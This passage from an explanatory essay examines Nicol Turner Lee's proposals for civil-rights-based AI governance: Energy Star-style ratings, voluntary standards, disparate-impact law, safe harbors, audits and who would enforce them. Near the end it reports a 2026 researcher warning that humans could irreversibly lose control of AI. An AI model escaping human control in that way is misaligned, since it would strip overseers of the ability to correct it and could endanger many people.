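It's less clear who would award the rating or check that a company deserved it. At an MIT Technology Review conference, covered in TechTarget's *AI systems need Energy Star-like rating, says policy expert*, Turner Lee said the rating should show whether a system meets federal standards. She said policymakers should set the limits, and testing was the job of the scientist or the organization licensing the system. If developers do the testing that earns them the rating, someone else needs to verify it.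 At the webinar, she acknowledged that she was still proposing a self-regulatory framework, which "has its good and its bad".

A more basic problem is that in most of the cases Turner Lee worries about, the person who would read the label doesn't choose the product. John Breyault of the National Consumers League, a panelist, said a shopper can choose a refrigerator with the Energy Star label, but a defendant can't choose to be sentenced without an algorithm. Russell Wald of Stanford added that job applicants aren't really consumers, and that a borrower who badly needs the bank with the lowest rate has little choice either.

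Labels have mixed effects even when shoppers can choose. In *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information*, the economist Sébastien Houde found that some US refrigerator buyers would pay far more for the Energy Star label than they would save on energy, others looked at electricity costs and ignored the label, and some seemed to care about neither. Energy use is also easier to rate than fairness. A laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use, but as the dispute over COMPAS showed, a risk score can pass one reasonable test of fairness and fail another.

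A rating could still influence the banks, employers and agencies that buy these systems. Breyault suggested that the government refuse to buy AI that doesn't meet an agreed standard. For high-risk uses he preferred the approach of Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies that electrical products are safe. Building codes and insurers often require its mark, so people can plug in a coffeemaker without checking for it. Turner Lee was open to combining the two models, and ended by saying that "we need something".

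The federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration later considered a similar idea. In *Market Development* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability, it suggested that certification like Energy Star's could help build a market for trustworthy AI. The discussion cites 23 attorneys general, among others, but doesn't credit Turner Lee. Energy Star is an obvious comparison, so the agency may well have thought of it without her.

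### Can voluntary standards work?

Two months after the webinar, Turner Lee's center held an event on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding set of principles. The Brookings commentary that followed, *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*, argues against self-regulation on the grounds that companies generally profit from AI's opacity, including from what they infer about users who haven't disclosed their race or other traits. It adds that asking companies to give that up may be too ambitious, and that without enforcement or a central governing body, self-regulation is "insufficient to guard against potential harms".

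The commentary's reasoning is sound, though it doesn't measure how much companies earn from opacity. Another panelist at the October webinar, Miriam Vogel, described a related incentive. She runs EqualAI, an organization that trains executives in responsible AI. She said that a company that checks its system for bias creates a document listing its own weaknesses, which others can use against it in court. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against checking too thoroughly.

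Vogel still defended voluntary standards, mainly because they can start sooner. Companies were already using AI widely, she argued, and couldn't wait years for regulators to settle the rules. In EqualAI's program, senior executives spend about six months learning from specialists and discussing their problems in confidence, and then receive a badge to display online. The badge shows that an executive took the course, but not that the company's algorithms are fair. Vogel wanted both self-regulation and government rules, and called choosing between them "a false choice."

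Wald gave two reasons to think professional norms can work. Stanford's AI institute made researchers who applied for its grants explain the possible social effects of their projects, and some were relieved to be asked. He also recalled that colleagues had shunned a scientist in China who violated the norms around CRISPR, the gene-editing technology. Both examples come from academic research, where scientists depend on each other for funding and publication, so they have more to fear from their peers' disapproval than a company selling hiring software does.

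Voluntary standards can also become a basis for law. NTIA quotes a comment from the Policing Project at New York University that LEED, a voluntary certification for environmentally friendly buildings, gave lawmakers an objective standard on which to base building regulations. BBB National Programs, which runs certification schemes and so has an interest in them, told the agency that a good scheme needs consistent standards, independent review and recognition from regulators. Their potential use in law is probably the best argument for voluntary standards, because it addresses the complaint that they are too vague to enforce. But this depends on regulators eventually using them, as building codes did with UL's mark.

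Turner Lee's own position moved in that direction. In 2019 she recommended audits as a best practice for companies. At the September 2025 hearing, she told lawmakers that people would be exploited without "clear measures that ensure human oversight, disclosures and independent audits" (Broadband Breakfast, *Lawmakers Warned of Risks in Chilling State AI Regulation*, 2025).

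## What would AI governance built on civil rights require?

Turner Lee's proposals for new law come from the 2019 Brookings paper, a 2022 commentary from her center and her 2025 testimony to Congress. Together, they call for Congress to clarify how civil rights law applies to automated decisions, set rules for audits in areas such as credit and hiring, pass a data privacy law, and give regulators enough money and independence to do their work. The 2019 paper also proposes relaxing some rules so that companies could look for bias and try out new products without breaking the law.

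### Does existing law already cover algorithms?

In their 2019 Brookings paper, Turner Lee and her co-authors asked Congress to clarify the law but didn't suggest any wording. They hoped engineers who knew which rules were non-negotiable would design more carefully. One useful clarification would be whether credit law protects people who never see the advertisement for a cheaper card.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, has objected that existing law already covers algorithms. If a bank can't turn people away because of their race, it can't use software to do so either.

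Turner Lee now accepts much of this. In 2025 she told Congress that existing rules make it "explicitly unlawful for AI to deny opportunities to consumers", whoever they are and wherever they live. Her claim is broader than the law, which lets a lender refuse anyone for a good enough reason and doesn't make a person's address a protected trait. In the June 2026 Brookings podcast *Understanding Pope Leo’s AI encyclical*, she repeated that existing laws should govern AI models.

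She had sounded less sure at a December 2022 event, recorded in Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), where she asked whether civil rights law was "agile enough" for people to take algorithms to court. Her doubt is compatible with her later statements, because a law can forbid something and still be very hard to use.

In a disparate-impact claim about hiring, the applicant first has to show that a particular practice excludes a protected class at a higher rate. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer shows this, the applicant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that would have served the employer as well and that the employer refused to adopt.

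Suppose a company's software ranks 1,000 applicants and picks 200 for interviews. It picks 160 of the 700 white applicants, or 23 percent, and 40 of the 300 Black applicants, or 13 percent. These figures would support the first step, but a rejected applicant doesn't have them and may not know that software did the ranking. Showing that a different model would have worked as well is harder, because it usually requires the training data or the model itself.

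Two panelists at the 2022 event described gaps in the legal power to scrutinize algorithms. Alex Engler, then a fellow at Brookings, said some federal agencies can demand a company's data and code, but those that can't are unable to enforce even current law on algorithms. Jerome Greco, a defense lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, said police use facial recognition to decide whose photograph to show a witness. Prosecutors then rely on the witness and never present the software's match at trial, so Greco gets no hearing to challenge it. He said a statute could provide one.

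The need for new law varies by sector. Lenders already have to give rejected applicants their reasons, and in 2023 the CFPB said that using a complicated model does not excuse them from this. Federal law gives rejected job applicants no general right to an explanation, so a disclosure rule would add more protection in hiring than in credit.

Harlan Yu, who runs Upturn, a technology and justice group, told the 2022 audience that many agencies already had the authority they needed. He said the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission could treat discrimination as an unfair business practice. The CFPB had begun doing this earlier that year, but in 2023 a federal court in Texas ruled that Congress hadn't given it that power. Castro is right that discrimination by software is already illegal in the areas the statutes cover, but new law could still give people the evidence to prove it and settle what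 regulators may do about it.

### The dispute over disparate impact

Turner Lee's program depends heavily on disparate-impact liability, which requires no proof of intent.

The case against this kind of liability is serious. Groups differ on average in income, schooling and credit history, often because of discrimination by someone other than the company being sued. An accurate model of who will repay a loan will reflect those differences, so almost any useful model will show some racial gap. Defending the model in court is expensive, so the company may find it cheaper to make the approval rates match. The simplest way to do that is to hold applicants of different races to different standards, which is disparate treatment.

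Something similar happened without software in New Haven, Connecticut. The city threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than Black candidates and it feared a disparate-impact suit. Firefighters who had done well sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against them because of their race. Justice Antonin Scalia warned that disparate-impact law might conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

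Turner Lee cites an article on the other side, *The Legal Doctrine That Will Be Key to Preventing AI Discrimination*, written for Brookings in 2024 by Chiraag Bains, a former Biden White House official. The basic argument for the doctrine is that software has no motives, so if plaintiffs always had to prove intent, they would lose most cases in which a model had learned to discriminate by itself.

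The doctrine also requires less than its critics fear, because a company can keep a model that has a good justification and no better alternative. Software makes alternatives easier to find. Suppose one version of a lending model is right 80 percent of the time and approves Black applicants at 65 percent of the white rate. A second version, with slightly different inputs, is right 79.8 percent of the time and approves them at 85 percent of the white rate. A lender that chooses the second version changes its criteria but still applies the same ones to every applicant.

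A critic could answer that choosing a model for its racial results is still a decision based on race, and the Supreme Court hasn't settled how *Ricci* applies to such a choice. Companies have the strongest incentive to equalize results across racial groups when they can't tell what counts as an adequate justification for a disparity. That is probably the best reason for Congress to clarify the law, as Turner Lee asks.

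### Safe harbors and sandboxes

The 2019 Brookings paper suggests a safe harbor for companies that collect sensitive information, such as race, specifically to detect and reduce bias. Under this rule, collecting the information for that purpose would not count as a violation. A lender might ask applicants their race, keep the answers out of the lending model, and use them only to compare approval rates. Credit rules already contain a narrow version, which lets lenders ask about race for certain tests of their own compliance and keep the results confidential if they correct the problems they find.

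If a safe harbor protected a company's decisions as well as its testing, a lender could find a large racial gap, do nothing about it and escape liability.

The paper's own model for a safe harbor is broader. It is based on Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The paper suggests exempting algorithm operators from liability in some contexts while keeping them liable where "harms are easier to identify". Section 230 is a poor comparison because a lender that uses an algorithm is making its own decision. The exemption would also cover harms that are hard to identify, and much of the paper is about how easily people miss algorithmic bias.

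A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial period in which some rules are relaxed. The paper recommends sandboxes for technology that existing regulations don't clearly cover, and notes that the US Treasury had recently proposed them for financial companies. For example, a regulator might let a lender try a new scoring method on 5,000 applicants for a year with less paperwork if the lender reports its approval rates by race every month.

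People in the trial could get weaker protection than everyone else, perhaps without knowing it. Turner Lee and her co-authors say that sandboxes need active oversight, but they don't say which rules a regulator may never relax. A safer version would keep the ban on discrimination fully in force and require the company to compensate anyone the trial harmed. It would also need a regulator with enough staff to read the monthly reports, because without supervision the sandbox would simply exempt the company from the relaxed rules.

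### Audits and privacy

The 2022 Brookings commentary recommended that Congress give clear guidance on auditing automated decisions in credit, housing, hiring, education and health care. Turner Lee told Congress in 2025 that AI systems need audits and human oversight, and that people deserve to know how these systems collect their data, which decisions machines make, and what say they have in the outcome.

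When audits are mandatory, someone still has to decide what counts as failing. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year and publish how often the tool selects people of each race and sex. The law sets no minimum ratio between those rates, and it largely leaves employers to judge whether their own tools are covered. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found published audits from only 18. The others may have had no covered tool or ignored the law, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

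Human oversight can also become a formality. Turner Lee warned Congress about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. Social workers in Allegheny County avoided it to some extent, rejecting the child welfare tool's risk classification about a third of the time. But a law requiring human review would have to give reviewers the time and authority to disagree.

Turner Lee also wants a federal privacy law, partly because AI systems that act more independently need more data about the people they serve. Such a law could limit the data companies use to infer someone's race, but it could also stop them from collecting the data they need to test for bias. The 2019 paper warned that tighter limits on personal data could leave models "more prone to bias". Her privacy law would therefore need an exception for bias testing, much like the narrower safe harbor.

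### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House's Blueprint set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. Turner Lee moderated the December 2022 discussion that preceded the Brookings commentary.

The commentary calls the exclusion of law enforcement perhaps the Blueprint's greatest limitation. Facial recognition can lead to false arrests, yet the Blueprint exempted even federal bodies such as the Capitol police, airport security and border protection. The commentary argues that the exemption may allow excessive surveillance of people of color and immigrants to continue, and that it leaves people with little recourse if the software misidentifies them. At the event, Yu was likewise "extremely troubled" by the legal disclaimer that created the exemption, though he thought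 politics had made it necessary and still considered the document a major step forward.

The commentary attributes three recommendations to panelists, including two to include law enforcement and to write separate rules for sectors such as housing and health care. In Brookings' transcript, Engler and Yu defended sector rules at length. Engler argued that agencies know their own fields and can fit rules to particular uses. Yu added that treating a tenant's rejection as a housing problem brings in people who understand housing and allows solutions that have nothing to do with software.

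Engler also acknowledged the drawback that an agency can do nothing if it doesn't want to act. He said there had been very little progress on insurance, access to education or law enforcement. When an earlier executive order asked agencies to describe their authority over algorithms, almost all ignored it, and only the Department of Health and Human Services gave a thorough answer.

The alternative is a single law like the European Union's AI Act, though Engler thought a law covering so many uses would be extremely hard to write. The EU passed the act in 2024 but has since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives Engler's warning some support, although a late law may still protect more people than an agency that never acts.

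The third recommendation is to revisit existing civil rights law. The commentary says the White House should create a new civil rights commission to evaluate the law's "agility" in the digital environment. It doesn't name the panelist who suggested this. The wording resembles Turner Lee's question at the event about whether the law was agile enough. The commentary also doesn't explain why the country needs a new commission when it has had a US Commission on Civil Rights since 1957. Either commission could find gaps in the law, but only Congress could fill them. The commentary concludes that legislation "might be the only way to make these rights stick".

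### Who would enforce the rules?

Turner Lee told Congress in September 2025 that the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau were a defense against deceptive and unfair AI, and that recent funding cuts and challenges to agencies' independence put that defense at risk. She asked that the agencies have enough money and staff who understand the technology.

Federal agencies were by then retreating from disparate impact altogether. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to stop using the doctrine as much as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination, told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In November the CFPB proposed removing the doctrine from its credit rules, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed withdrawing its own disparate-impact regulations.

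These steps don't abolish the doctrine. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act includes it. It is less secure in credit, where the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether it applies. People can still bring their own lawsuits, but they usually have to sue before they can demand a company's records, while an agency can often investigate first. The federal retreat therefore does the most damage in the cases Turner Lee worries about, where the evidence is inside a company's software.

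States have taken on some of the work. Turner Lee told Congress that 38 states had enacted more than 100 AI measures in 2025. She stressed that both parties were involved, citing the Massachusetts student loan settlement and one in Texas over AI in hospitals. She described the Texas case as holding hospitals accountable, but the state settled with Pieces Technologies, the company that sold them the software.

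In July 2025, the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The administration's AI Action Plan still proposed to withhold AI funding from states with "burdensome" rules, and Turner Lee warned that such a vague word could discourage states from protecting consumers. In December, Trump went further by issuing an executive order against state AI laws. In Brookings' *Tech outlooks for 2026* (2026), Turner Lee objected that states could lose federal broadband money while the White House was doing nothing to protect consumers.

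Her colleague Darrell West replied that the order was narrower than many people realized, with exceptions for matters such as local permits for data centers. But he feared that even a three-year pause would be too long, because by then AI would be part of everything people do online. An executive order can't undo a state law, which takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. In spring 2026 the administration was asking Congress for such an act, according to Nam's opinion article *An AI threat looms, and we are not prepared*, which criticizes the plan.

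Some states and cities have enacted rules like the ones Turner Lee wants, though there is no evidence that her work led to them. Besides New York City's audits, an Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. It also requires them to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions. Colorado passed a broader law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but postponed it in 2025.

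Congress has done less. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which Turner Lee praised in her testimony, deals with sexual images shared without consent. It doesn't clarify civil rights law, require bias audits or protect data privacy more generally. In June 2026 she still described consumer protection from AI as unresolved.

### Present harms and artificial general intelligence

Turner Lee argued in her 2025 testimony that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) shouldn't distract Congress from the harm that existing AI systems do. AGI usually means AI that matches or surpasses human abilities, but she pointed out that companies define the term differently and that the specific benefits of AGI were unclear. She noted that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI expected AGI within a few years, but gave more weight to researchers who thought it would take much longer or might never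 arrive.

Turner Lee's skeptical sources on AGI date from February to May 2025. They include a survey in which more than three-quarters of members of an association of AI researchers doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so these forecasts are now weak support for treating AGI as remote.

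Turner Lee's main argument doesn't depend on AGI timelines. A lender's model can treat people unfairly whether AGI is two years away or fifty, and the victims need a remedy. It is harder to decide how to divide limited attention between current harms and long-term risks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, from July 2025, urged policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks, but also to understand the long-term threat.

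That division seems harder to defend if the threat is close. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term", and said that most people could die. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that other leading researchers backed the warning. If they are right, Congress can't wait until it has dealt with biased lending to address this risk.

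Turner Lee's colleagues took up the question in two Brookings discussions that month. West discussed safety proposals with Tom Wheeler and Bill Galston in *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* (2026). Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan considered whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats in *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). Brookings scholars speak for themselves, so these discussions don't establish what Turner Lee thinks.

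Turner Lee had commented on a related proposal in June, when the White House announced voluntary government testing of the most advanced models. On the Brookings podcast, Tabassi doubted that a voluntary scheme could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Turner Lee's first reaction was that such models should of course be tested, since nobody wants AI that can be turned into a weapon. But she was uneasy about giving the government sole oversight of them.
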